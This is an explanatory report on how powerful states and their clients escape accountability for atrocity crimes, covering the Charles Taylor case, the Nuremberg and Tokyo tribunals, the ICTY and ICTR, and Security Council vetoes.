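# How great powers and their clients escape accountability for mass atrocities

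## The rules against mass atrocities and who enforces them

Mass atrocities are deliberate, large-scale crimes, mostly against civilians and prisoners. Since 1945 states have written treaties that outlaw them, set up courts to try the people responsible, and given the United Nations Security Council power to act against governments. These rules formally bind strong and weak states alike, but they have mostly not been enforced against the strongest states or the governments that rely on them for arms, money or diplomatic cover. This is usually called impunity, meaning that nobody prosecutes, sanctions or intervenes even though the rules provide for it and the evidence would support it.

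### The crimes

Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes are known as atrocity crimes. Most courts now use the definitions in the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021), the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague.

A person commits genocide by doing any of five things in order to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group: killing its members, seriously harming them in body or mind, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, or forcibly moving its children to another group. Intent is the hardest part to prove, according to the United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes*. Destroying a group's culture is not enough, nor is planning to scatter its members. The definition also leaves out political groups, so a government that kills hundreds of thousands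 of its opponents solely for their politics may be guilty of crimes against humanity but has not committed genocide. States that have joined the 1948 Genocide Convention (153 by April 2022) must prevent the crime as well as punish it.

Crimes against humanity include murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, torture, rape, persecution and apartheid, when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The attack must follow the policy of a state or an organisation, and the accused must know about the attack. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused intended to destroy a group or that there was a war.

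War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict. Some are easy to recognise, such as killing prisoners, taking hostages and aiming at civilians. Others require judgement. An attack on a military target is a crime if the attacker knows that the harm to civilians will be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage, and much of the argument over bombing is about what counts as clearly excessive.

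Aggression differs from the atrocity crimes because it concerns the decision to use force against another state rather than the conduct of the fighting. Only someone able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, and the act must be a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Diplomats also speak of ethnic cleansing, which no treaty defines as a separate crime. In 2005, heads of government accepted that every state must protect its own population from ethnic cleansing and the three atrocity crimes. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect exists to promote that commitment.

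### Who can act, and what each lacks

The Security Council has the widest powers. It can bind all 193 UN members, impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise force (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*). It can also give the ICC jurisdiction over a situation (a referral) or have the court suspend a case for twelve months at a time (a deferral). But it has no army and must borrow troops from member states, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision.

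The ICC tries individuals. A member state or the Council can refer a situation to it, or the prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' approval. As a court of last resort, it must leave a case alone while a state with jurisdiction is genuinely dealing with it. It had 125 member states in late 2026 (van den Berg, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026), and its reach over non-members is limited and disputed. It has no police force, so under the Rome Statute states arrest suspects, hand them over and imprison those convicted.

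The International Court of Justice (ICJ), also in The Hague, decides disputes between states. It can rule that a state has broken the Genocide Convention, but it cannot try individuals. It can hear a case only if the states concerned have consented to its jurisdiction, as the lawyer Marc Weller explains in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). If the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where permanent members can again use their veto.

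National courts have police to enforce their orders, but only inside their own borders. Many can use universal jurisdiction, the power to try grave crimes that foreigners committed abroad against other foreigners. UNRIC's *War crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, ethnic cleansing*, a UN guide to the terms, mentions such trials in Belgium, Switzerland and Canada.

Two kinds of immunity can block prosecution in foreign courts. Personal immunity protects heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers while they hold office, whatever they have done. Functional immunity covers current and former officials for acts they carried out on behalf of the state, but governments disagree about whether it extends to atrocity crimes. Neither is a defence at the ICC, whose treaty makes official rank irrelevant.

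### Six steps from evidence to prison

For any of this to end in punishment, six things have to happen:

1. Investigators gather evidence.
2. Some court or other body has jurisdiction.
3. That body decides to act.
4. A state or a peacekeeping force takes the suspect into custody.
5. The court gives judgment.
6. A state carries the judgment out.

The order can vary a little, since suspects often contest jurisdiction after a court has charged them, but the steps depend on one another. The ICC, for instance, must hold its trials in the presence of the accused, so even a perfect case can't go to trial if no government will make the arrest. Anyone who wants to protect a suspect needs to block only one step and can choose the easiest. They can turn investigators away, stay out of the treaty, vote down a referral, offer asylum, frighten the judges, or release the convict early. Measures against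 a whole state, such as sanctions, don't require custody, but they still need evidence, a body with the authority to act, a decision, and governments willing to carry it out.

### The case of Charles Taylor

Charles Taylor launched a rebellion in Liberia in 1989 and won the presidency in 1997. According to Human Rights Watch's *Even a 'Big Man' Must Face Justice* (2012), people voted under an implicit threat that he would resume the war if he lost. He traded arms for diamonds with the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army in neighbouring Sierra Leone notorious for hacking off civilians' limbs. In 2002 the UN and Sierra Leone founded the Special Court for Sierra Leone, with local and international staff, to try those who bore the greatest responsibility for the country's war.

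The prosecutor had enough evidence to indict Taylor on 17 counts. The court approved the indictment under seal on 7 March 2003, and the prosecutor made it public on 4 June. The court had jurisdiction only over crimes committed in Sierra Leone since 30 November 1996, which excluded the first five years of the war there and everything Taylor's forces had done in Liberia. Taylor's lawyers argued that a sitting head of state was immune. In May 2004 the appeals judges rejected that argument, ruling that the sovereign equality of states does not prevent an international court from prosecuting a head of state.

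Enforcement failed at the stage of taking Taylor into custody. He was in Ghana for peace talks on the day the indictment became public. The Ghanaian government declined to detain him and lent him a presidential plane to fly home. According to a Human Rights Watch chronology (2012), he resigned on 11 August, with rebels advancing on his capital, and left for Nigeria, where he moved into a government guesthouse.

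Nigeria had not acted alone. The International Justice Monitor, a site that followed the trial, describes a deal between the UN, the United States, the African Union and the West African regional bloc to get Taylor out of Liberia. *Liberia's Post-War Recovery* (Cook, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes a former US ambassador to Nigeria who told Congress that the Nigerian president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had acted "with our full knowledge and concurrence". Congress had appropriated $22 million for the court, so Washington was helping to pay for the trial while it backed the exile that prevented it. There was a serious reason for the exile. Liberia's warring parties signed a peace accord one week after Taylor left, and Cook counts his departure among the things that made it possible.

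The court had little leverage because the Security Council had never given it powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which would have obliged every UN member to cooperate. Cook suggests that American misgivings about the prosecutor may partly explain why. Interpol circulated a notice seeking Taylor's arrest, but Nigeria did not act on it. Its government cited its sovereignty and an asylum agreement that contained no provision for withdrawal, and Obasanjo would consider a transfer only if an elected Liberian government asked for one. Some observers suspected that Obasanjo also did not want to help set a precedent for indicting other African heads of state.

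By early 2006 Nigeria faced more pressure to stop sheltering Taylor. A US appropriations law would bar aid to Nigeria unless the American president reported on efforts to secure his surrender. Some members of Congress wanted to make aid to Liberia depend on a formal request for him. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who became Liberia's president that January, had said that Taylor was not an immediate priority. In March she made the request anyway. She later said she had acted partly because of pressure affecting Liberia's development money, and she called that pressure unfair.

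On 25 March Nigeria announced that Liberia was free to take Taylor, but refused to arrest him. "Taylor is not a prisoner here", a presidential spokesperson said. Two days later Taylor disappeared. Obasanjo was due to meet President Bush on 29 March, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2006) had already put Taylor on the agenda. American officials reportedly suggested that Bush would cancel unless Taylor was found. Nigerian police caught him at the Cameroonian border, and the news came hours before the meeting was to begin. Some analysts found the timing suspicious, though Cook found that none had offered evidence of a staged capture. Nigeria flew Taylor to Liberia. The Security Council had authorised UN peacekeepers the previous November to arrest him there, and they took him to the court in Freetown.

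The Special Court for Sierra Leone moved Charles Taylor's trial to The Hague for fear of unrest in West Africa. The Dutch would host it only if another country agreed to imprison him if he was convicted. At first no country offered, but the United Kingdom did so in June 2006. On 26 April 2012 the judges found Taylor guilty on all 11 counts that remained after an amendment, for aiding and abetting the rebels' crimes and for planning some of their attacks. They did not accept that he had commanded the rebels. He was sentenced to 50 years, and the appeals judges upheld both the conviction and the sentence (Residual Special Court for Sierra Leone, *Charles Taylor*) in 2013 (VOA, *Key Dates in Charles Taylor's Life*).

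The legal case against Taylor hardly changed between 2003 and 2006, but Nigeria came to have more to lose by keeping him. Pressure to give him up worked because Nigeria wanted things that Washington could withhold. A host country that did not depend on other states could probably have kept him.

### Telling protection from indifference

Suspects also go free because nobody cares enough to pursue them. From the outside, this neglect looks the same as protection, since neither leads to a trial. Protection involves a deliberate act that breaks one of the six steps, such as a vote against a referral, a threat against a court, or an exemption written into a resolution. Arms deliveries also count if the supplier knows what the recipient's forces are doing, because they help keep a perpetrator in power and so out of custody.

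By this test, Ghana protected Taylor by lending the plane, and Nigeria protected him by granting asylum. Human Rights Watch (2006) described the asylum as a temporary measure supported by the United States and the African Union, which makes them party to the protection. American conduct over the next two years is harder to classify. It looks more like indifference, because officials periodically called for Taylor to face justice but offered few concrete suggestions for how to achieve this.

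An act can meet the test whatever its motive. Taylor's exile helped to end a war but still broke the chain. In October 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, threatened to "end the ICC" if the court did not end what he called its threats, and American sanctions on it are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. The United States holds that no international court may try the nationals of a state that has not joined it. Whatever the merits of that argument, the threat is a deliberate act aimed at the court's ability to work.

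The test will miss cases in which a government gets its way without leaving a trace. For example, other states may drop a draft resolution because they expect a veto, and the record then shows only inaction. A finding that a government was indifferent also does not clear it, at least for genocide, because the Genocide Convention requires states to try to prevent it.

Many perpetrators escape trial without a great power's protection. In 2012 Human Rights Watch found former field commanders and allies of Taylor living freely in Liberia and Sierra Leone, some of them in government posts, and put much of the blame on a lack of political will in those countries. Sierra Leone still had an amnesty from a 1999 peace deal. In Liberia, Prince Johnson, a faction leader who had presided over the videotaped killing of President Samuel Doe, won a Senate seat in 2005. Sirleaf reportedly opposed a war crimes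 tribunal for Liberia, arguing that it might reignite old conflicts. The absence of a trial is therefore weak evidence that a great power protected someone. Showing that it did requires identifying the specific act and the step in the enforcement process that the act blocked.

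## Courts set up by the victors, from Nuremberg to the 1990s

Governments that set up a court also decide whom it may try. If they exclude themselves, they don't need to hide evidence or threaten judges to escape trial, because the court has no jurisdiction over them. The four powers that defeated Germany excluded themselves in London in the summer of 1945.

### The London Charter

The *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* (1945) created the court that sat at Nuremberg. The United States, France, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed it on 8 August, two days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and one day before that of Nagasaki. The charter gave the tribunal power to try only people who had acted "in the interests of the European Axis countries". Each signatory appointed one judge and one alternate, and a conviction needed three of the four votes. Neither side could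 challenge a judge or appeal the judgment. Some of the charter's negotiators went on to apply it. Iona Nikitchenko, a Soviet delegate, became the Soviet judge, and Robert Jackson, the US Supreme Court justice who led the American delegation, became the chief American prosecutor.

The negotiators knew that singling out the Axis would look one-sided. One draft made aggression a crime only if the Axis powers had carried it out, and Jackson objected. "If it is a good rule of law, it should bind us all," he told the other delegates in July. The Soviet jurist Aron Trainin replied that no power had a right to aggression, but that this tribunal existed to try Axis criminals. The *Minutes of Conference Session of August 2, 1945* (1945) record that in the last days of the talks Jackson still had difficulties with a draft that the British and Soviet delegations had approved. The final text mentions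 the Axis only in the sentence about whom the tribunal may try. The definitions of the crimes name no country, as Jackson wanted, but the tribunal could apply them only to the losers, as the Soviet Union wanted.

The new charge of crimes against humanity covered what a government did to its own people, which the laws of war had never done. But the Charter required a connection with another crime in the tribunal's jurisdiction, which in practice meant the war. A stray semicolon in the text left it unclear whether this condition applied to murder and extermination or only to persecution. The four powers made it apply to all these crimes with a protocol of 6 October, which a note to the *Agreement signed at London August 8, 1945* (1945) mentions. The judges then declined to treat the persecution of German Jews before September 1939 as a crime against humanity, because the prosecutors had not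 proved the connection.

Jackson had explained in London why he wanted crimes against humanity tied to war. He said American governments had always held that the way Germany treated its inhabitants was no affair of other states, and that only an illegal war changed this. He then mentioned "some regrettable circumstances at times in our own country", in which minorities were unfairly treated. In 1945 Southern states still segregated Black Americans by law and kept most of them from voting, and lynch mobs rarely faced trial. A charge that covered peacetime persecution could have applied to these abuses too. Jackson offered the remark to illustrate a general principle, so it doesn't prove that segregation was his main worry. The Soviet Union, with its labour camps, and Britain and France, with their colonies, had just as much to fear from a wider charge. States left the link to war out of the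 Rome Statute half a century later.

### What the Nuremberg judges left out

Allied conduct came up in the courtroom anyway, and the Soviet Union itself raised the most damaging case. In the spring of 1940 its secret police had shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners, several thousand of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. The Nuremberg indictment charged the Germans with killing 11,000 Polish officers at Katyn in September 1941. The Soviet prosecutors submitted a Soviet state commission's report and argued that it was conclusive, because the Charter required the judges to take notice of official Allied reports without further proof. The judges let the defence reply, heard three witnesses from each side in July 1946, and left Katyn out of their judgment. They could not have convicted the real culprits, because the tribunal could try only people who had acted for the Axis.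 The Soviet government admitted responsibility in 1990.

The tribunal also tried German leaders for planning the invasion of Poland, which the Soviet Union had invaded too. A secret protocol to the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939 had divided Poland and much of eastern Europe between the two countries. Alfred Seidl, a defence lawyer, offered the judges a copy. They refused it because he would not say where he got it, though they let witnesses describe its contents from memory. The judgment does not mention the protocol.

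British and American bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of German civilians, so the prosecutors brought almost no charges over the bombing of cities, even for the German raids. Telford Taylor, one of the American prosecutors, later wrote that the Allies had been far more successful than Germany at destroying cities, which left no basis for a charge. The omission protected Hermann Göring's air force as well as the Allied air staffs, and left the people bombed in Warsaw and Rotterdam without a judgment.

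Katyn is the worst of the three because one of the prosecuting governments tried to hang other people for a massacre it had committed itself, which goes further than selectively leaving a crime uncharged.

### Tokyo

General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, set up the International Military Tribunal for the Far East in January 1946. Its eleven judges all came from Allied countries. It sat from 3 May 1946 to 12 November 1948 and left nearly 50,000 pages of records, according to the US State Department's *Apprehension and punishment of Japanese war criminals*.

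| | Nuremberg | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Indicted | 24 | 28 |
| Died or found unfit before judgment | 2 | 3 |
| Convicted | 19 | 25 |
| Acquitted | 3 | 0 |
| Sentenced to death | 12 | 7 |
| Executed | 10 | 7 |

Two of the men sentenced to death at Nuremberg were not hanged. Göring killed himself the night before the executions, and the judges had tried Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, in his absence. The industrialist Gustav Krupp was too ill to stand trial, though American courts later tried other industrialists.

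Emperor Hirohito was not among the 28 accused at Tokyo. The National WWII Museum's *The Fate of Emperor Hirohito* explains that he held supreme power under the constitution of the time, and that Washington remained undecided about whether to try him until the end of 1945. That November, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to find out whether Hirohito had committed war crimes. The National Diet Library's *Telegram, MacArthur to Eisenhower* summarises his reply of 25 January 1946, in which he reported no evidence against the emperor and warned that a prosecution would cause turmoil and force the United States to keep more people in Japan for longer. A week before the trial opened, Acheson (1946), in *Circular telegram*, informed American diplomats that the war crimes directive "specifically excludes any action against Emperor" until further orders, which never came.

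The emperor's exemption was deliberate, even if MacArthur was right about the turmoil, just as the diplomats who sent Charles Taylor to Nigeria may have been right about the peace. The exemption also damaged the trial of everyone else. William Webb, the Australian who presided, argued that the judges should take the emperor's immunity into account when sentencing the men who had served him.

The Unit 731 bargain was harder to excuse. Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit in occupied Manchuria, led by a surgeon, Ishii Shiro. It had germ-breeding facilities, prisons for its human test subjects and a crematorium for their bodies, according to a US Senate speech in the Congressional Record (1999). American intelligence officers wanted the results of its experiments. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* describes two memoranda of July 1947 by Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief,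 which show that the Americans offered cash and other rewards as well as immunity. The Tokyo trial did not cover the unit's crimes, and Ishii never stood trial. Soviet officials had pressed for an affidavit about human experiments to be used at Tokyo, but the prosecution never produced it, according to *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. In 1949 the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese for biological warfare at Khabarovsk, and Washington dismissed the trial as propaganda.

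The court also did not examine the atomic bombs, which had killed well over 100,000 people. Defence lawyers tried to introduce evidence about them, but a majority of the judges refused it. The Indian judge, Radhabinod Pal, dissented from the whole judgment and would have acquitted every defendant. He wrote that if anything in the Pacific war resembled the orders of the Nazi leaders, it was the decision to use the bomb. He also held that aggression had not been a crime when the accused went to war, so the victors were punishing them under a law made afterwards. The French delegate André Gros had raised the same concern in London, where he called the definition of the crime "a creation by four people who are just four individuals".

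Pal's argument is much stronger against the charge of aggression than against the rest of the case, because killing prisoners was a crime long before 1941. Pal accepted that Japanese troops had committed terrible atrocities, but he did not think the evidence tied these defendants to them. The majority thought it did for at least some of the defendants.

### "You did it too"

Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is the defence that the accuser has done the same thing. Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and then its navy, came closest to succeeding with it. A 1936 agreement barred submarines from sinking merchant ships before the people on board were safe. In written answers to Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet, stated that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first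 day in the war.

Kranzbühler was careful to use this to argue about what the rule was. In a passage quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, he told the court that the American admiralty had interpreted the agreement exactly as the German one had, and that this proved the German conduct was "perfectly legal". The practice of other navies is proper evidence of what the rule was. His argument was therefore not strictly tu quoque, in which a defendant admits that there is a rule and complains that others broke it too.

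The judges did not accept Allied practice as a defence. They found that Dönitz had broken the agreement by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones and by ordering his crews not to rescue survivors, though they did not find that he had ordered the killing of survivors. They did not base any part of his sentence on these breaches, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They sentenced him to ten years on other grounds.

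Tu quoque does not clear an accused person because the laws of war protect prisoners and civilians, who have no control over what their government does. If one side's crimes released the other from the rules, the rules would no longer apply in the very wars where people need them. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected the defence for similar reasons in January 2000, in a case about Bosnian Croats who had attacked a Muslim village. Tu quoque can show that a prosecutor is selective, but it does not make the accused innocent.

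A trial can be selective and still be fair. The Nuremberg defendants received the charges in a language they understood, had lawyers, and could call and cross-examine witnesses. The judges acquitted three of them over Nikitchenko's dissent. Facing History's *Establishing the Nuremberg Tribunal* recounts that Charles Wyzanski, an American judge, first thought the trial a "dangerous" precedent but had changed his mind by the end. Defenders of Nuremberg also argued that the victors had made rules in 1945 that would bind them later. Jackson said in his opening address that the law would be useful only if it also condemned aggression by other nations, including those sitting in judgment.

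### NATO before the Yugoslavia tribunal

Nobody could test that promise for decades, because states created no new international criminal court until the Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. Its statute had no equivalent of the Axis clause, so the tribunal could try people of any nationality for atrocity crimes committed there since 1991. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999 without the Council's authorisation, an international prosecutor could therefore investigate the pilots and commanders of three permanent members.

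Lawyers for Yugoslavia, a Russian parliamentary commission and others asked the prosecutor to act. In May 1999 she set up a committee to advise on whether to open an investigation. In its report, which the tribunal (ICTY) released in June 2000, the committee put civilian deaths at about 500. It worked entirely from documents, most of them public, and did not visit Yugoslavia or speak to anyone who had run the campaign. In February 2000 it sent NATO questions about specific incidents. NATO took three months to send a reply "couched in general terms" that did not address the incidents. The committee noted this, but still tended to assume that NATO's press statements were reliable.

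On 12 April 1999, an aircraft fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica and hit a passenger train that was crossing. The crew then aimed at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The committee accepted that the first strike was an accident. Its members had "divided views" about whether the crew had been reckless in the second, which would normally be a reason to investigate, but they agreed that the tribunal should not do so.

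Sixteen people died when NATO bombed the Serbian state television building in Belgrade, and broadcasts resumed within hours. The committee conceded that some experts might question the attack's legality if its only aim was to stop propaganda, but it accepted that NATO's main target was the military communications network. CBS News reported that Amnesty International singled out this strike in its criticism of the campaign.

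The committee recommended against investigating any of the incidents. It wrote that in every case either the law was not clear enough or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence against senior people, or against junior ones for especially heinous crimes. Carla Del Ponte, by then the prosecutor, accepted the advice. She told the Security Council that there had been "no deliberate targeting of civilians", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says NATO Didn't Commit War Crimes*. A review of press releases could not support such a confident statement.

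The decision can reasonably be defended. NATO flew more than 10,000 strike sorties, and 500 deaths do not suggest a policy of killing civilians. The committee found nothing to support charges of genocide or crimes against humanity. The tribunal also had extensive evidence of atrocities by Serb forces in Kosovo, and a prosecutor with limited staff has to choose which cases to pursue. But the argument from missing evidence is circular. NATO had the evidence and did not hand it over, and the committee then decided against looking for it partly because it was unlikely to get it. NATO countries also paid for much of the tribunal's work, and their troops made arrests for it in Bosnia. Nobody has shown that this influenced the committee, but an investigation would have set the tribunal against the states whose support it needed most.

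### The winning side in Rwanda

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), which the Security Council created in 1994, also had jurisdiction over both sides. Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people during the three-month genocide of the Tutsi that year. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel force, ended the genocide and has governed the country ever since. It allegedly killed between 25,000 and 45,000 civilians over the same three months, according to Human Rights Watch (2009). UN experts concluded in 1994 that some RPF members had committed crimes against humanity. President Paul Kagame and other officials have admitted that some soldiers killed civilians unlawfully, but the government insisted on dealing with them itself.

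Del Ponte, prosecutor for both tribunals, opened a secret investigation of the RPF in 2000. In a memoir quoted in *Carla Del Ponte Tells of Her Attempts to Investigate RPF* (2008), she wrote that the Rwandan authorities already controlled every stage of her office's work in the country. They also controlled access to the witnesses she needed for the genocide trials. Human Rights Watch (2003) reported that after she announced an investigation of RPF soldiers, Rwanda restricted the witnesses' travel and the tribunal had to suspend three trials. In July 2002 she asked the Security Council to make Rwanda cooperate. Five months later, after she had suspended the RPF inquiries, the Council issued a statement that reminded Rwanda of its obligations but imposed no penalty.

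Crisis Group's *The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda* (2003) describes a deal that the United States sponsored next. At a meeting in Washington in May 2003, the parties agreed in principle that Rwanda would try its own soldiers and the tribunal would step in only if those trials were inadequate. That August the Security Council split Del Ponte's job and gave the Rwandan half to Hassan Jallow, a Gambian judge.

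Sources disagree about how far Washington engineered Del Ponte's removal. *Rwanda is Said to Seek New Prosecutor for War Crimes Court* (Simons, 2003) cites diplomats and tribunal officials who said that Rwanda had campaigned for it with quiet American support. Florence Hartmann, Del Ponte's former spokesperson, alleged that American pressure had permanently ended the RPF cases, according to *Peace and Punishment* (2007), a report on her book. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, denied that there had been any pressure, and an article republished by the Global Policy Forum quotes a researcher who had studied the tribunal and saw "very valid reasons" to replace Del Ponte. Her office did have serious management problems. The American role in the Washington deal is better documented than the motive behind her removal, and the deal alone was enough to send the cases to Rwanda.

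Only one of them got far. On 5 June 1994 RPF soldiers shot 13 clergymen, including three bishops, and two other civilians near Kabgayi. In June 2008 Jallow told the Security Council that there was a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify a trial, but that he would hold back while Rwanda prosecuted four officers (ICTR, 2008). Two days later the tribunal's own judges refused to transfer a genocide suspect to Rwanda, partly because they thought defence witnesses there would be afraid to testify (ICTR, 2008).

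A Rwandan military court acquitted a general and a major that October and sentenced two captains to eight years each, as *Rwandan Military Court Acquits Two Officers and Sentences Two Others* (2008) reports. An appeal court cut the sentences to five years. The prosecution had treated the killings as a spontaneous act by junior soldiers. In a letter to Jallow, Human Rights Watch explained why it believed senior commanders had planned them. The commanders had ordered the clergy moved to a remote seminary and had sent its guards away. An officer then called the group to a meeting, where soldiers fired until a whistle blew. Afterwards he told survivors that a soldier mad with grief had done the shooting and then killed himself.

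The letter was a reply to one Jallow had written in June 2009, in which he said his office had no evidence of a planned operation. He also denied that fear of Rwanda had delayed any case, and said he would not indict people merely to balance the two sides. He pointed out that Rwanda had not threatened to stop cooperating since his office resumed its RPF investigations in 2004. Human Rights Watch answered that Rwanda had no need to, because he had not indicted anyone from the RPF. That seems the better explanation, since Rwanda had shut down three trials over the mere announcement of an inquiry. Rwanda's own courts offered little alternative. According to Human Rights Watch's *Law and Reality*, they had prosecuted 32 RPF soldiers for crimes committed in 1994 and sent 14 to prison, mostly for short terms.

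The Yugoslavia tribunal at least tried people from all sides of the local conflict. The Rwanda tribunal closed in 2015 after indicting 93 people, none of them for crimes committed by the RPF.

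## The veto: how one vote stops the Security Council

In November 1994 the Security Council voted to create the Rwanda tribunal by thirteen votes to one, with China abstaining. The vote against came from Rwanda, which held an elected seat and so had no veto. On 18 November 2024 fourteen members voted for a British and Sierra Leonean draft that called for a halt to the fighting in Sudan, but it failed because Russia, a permanent member, vetoed it.

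Both results follow from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. Besides the permanent members, the Council has ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. A draft on a substantive matter needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. The article requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has not treated an abstention as a veto since the 1940s, and the ICJ accepted this practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore decline to support a draft without blocking it. Procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, also need nine votes, but no member can veto them.

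The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) counts a permanent member's vote against a draft as a veto only if the draft had enough support to pass. On 30 October 2026 the Council voted on two drafts about Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims and mostly controls. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reported that the American draft won 11 votes and Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft then won three votes, with 11 abstentions and the United States against. The American vote was not a veto, because the draft was six short of the nine votes it needed.

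### The bargain of 1945

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the Council's voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by an independent group that follows the Council, sets out their reasons. Any member of the League of Nations' council had been able to block action, so giving that power to only five states looked like an improvement. The League had faltered without the United States, and the founders wanted the strongest states inside the new organisation. Enforcement might also need those states' troops, and the sponsoring governments told the San Francisco conference that they could not be expected to take on such duties because of a decision "in which they had not concurred".

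Smaller states objected to the veto, especially over the peaceful settlement of disputes. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy. The smaller states gave way. Amending the Charter requires the approval of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block an amendment to abolish the veto.

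### Who has used it, and on what

By early December 2026 the permanent members had cast 323 vetoes that can be attributed to a particular state: 158 by Russia or the Soviet Union, 94 by the United States, 30 by the United Kingdom, 23 by China and 18 by France. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 as of 7 April, and Russia and China have cast three more since. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard work on the Council's procedure, run the SCProcedure website. Security Council Report's count had already reached 320 by the end of 2025 because it includes two vetoes from private votes on choosing a secretary-general.

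Sixty of the vetoes only kept applicants out of the UN, and the Soviet Union cast 51 of those, often against the same country several times. Leaving out all sixty narrows the gap between Russia and the United States to 20 vetoes, 107 against 87. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since cast more than any other state, most often to protect Israel. France and the United Kingdom last cast a veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of its invasion of Panama.

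Vetoes have become much more frequent. According to Security Council Report, permanent members cast 36 vetoes on 30 drafts in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014, and 47 on 37 drafts in the next ten years. The average number of drafts blocked each year tripled, from 1.2 to 3.7.

Many vetoes have nothing to do with atrocities. In September 2026 Russia and China blocked an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran for another year. The vote was 11 to 2 with two abstentions, according to Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026). China blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal and for attacking Iran during negotiations. Russia also blocked an American draft on Western Sahara that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and closed the peacekeeping mission there in April 2027, according to Lederer's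 *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026). A rival Russian draft failed too, so the mission's mandate ran out the next day, six months sooner than under the American draft.

Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 58 draft resolutions that permanent members blocked between 2000 and September 2025. Russia vetoed all 18 that concerned Syria, and China joined it on ten. Another 20 concerned Israel and the Palestinians, but some were about matters such as the status of Jerusalem rather than the killing of civilians.

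### The main atrocity cases

The dates and votes below come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). Votes are for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Subject | Vetoed by | Vote | What the draft would have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Jan 2007 | Myanmar | China, Russia | 9–3–3 | Call on the army to stop attacking civilians in minority regions |
| 11 July 2008 | Zimbabwe | China, Russia | 9–5–1 | Ban arms sales; freeze the assets of President Robert Mugabe and 13 others and bar them from travel |
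| 4 Oct 2011 | Syria | China, Russia | 9–2–4 | Condemn the crackdown on protesters; consider further measures after 30 days |
| 4 Feb 2012 | Syria | China, Russia | 13–2–0 | Back an Arab League plan for a political transition |
| 19 July 2012 | Syria | China, Russia | 11–2–2 | Threaten sanctions unless the army pulled heavy weapons out of towns |
| 8 July 2015 | Srebrenica | Russia | 10–1–4 | Condemn the 1995 massacre as genocide |
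| 8 Oct 2016 | Syria | Russia | 11–2–2 | Demand an end to air strikes on Aleppo |
| 28 Feb 2017 | Syria | China, Russia | 9–3–3 | Impose sanctions over chemical weapons |
| 17 Nov 2017 | Syria | Russia | 12–2–1 | Keep chemical weapons investigators at work |
| 10 July 2020 | Syria | China, Russia | 13–2–0 | Keep two border crossings open for UN aid |
| 25 Feb 2022 | Ukraine | Russia | 11–1–3 | Deplore Russia's aggression |
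| 30 Sept 2022 | Ukraine | Russia | 10–1–4 | Condemn Russia's referendums in occupied regions |
| 8 Dec 2023 | Gaza | United States | 13–1–1 | Demand a humanitarian ceasefire |
| 22 Mar 2024 | Gaza | China, Russia | 11–3–1 | Support an immediate ceasefire linked to the release of hostages |
| 18 Nov 2024 | Sudan | Russia | 14–1–0 | Call for a halt to the fighting and protection of civilians |
| 20 Nov 2024 | Gaza | United States | 14–1–0 | Demand an unconditional ceasefire and the release of hostages |
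| 18 Sept 2025 | Gaza | United States | 14–1–0 | Demand a ceasefire, the release of hostages and an end to limits on aid |

SCProcedure lists 11 votes in favour of the Srebrenica draft, but there must have been 10, because one of the Council's 15 members voted against and four abstained. The Ukraine drafts dealt with aggression and annexation rather than atrocity crimes. The table leaves out the vetoed referral of Syria to the ICC in 2014 and a 2002 American veto over peacekeeping in Bosnia, which was really about the ICC.

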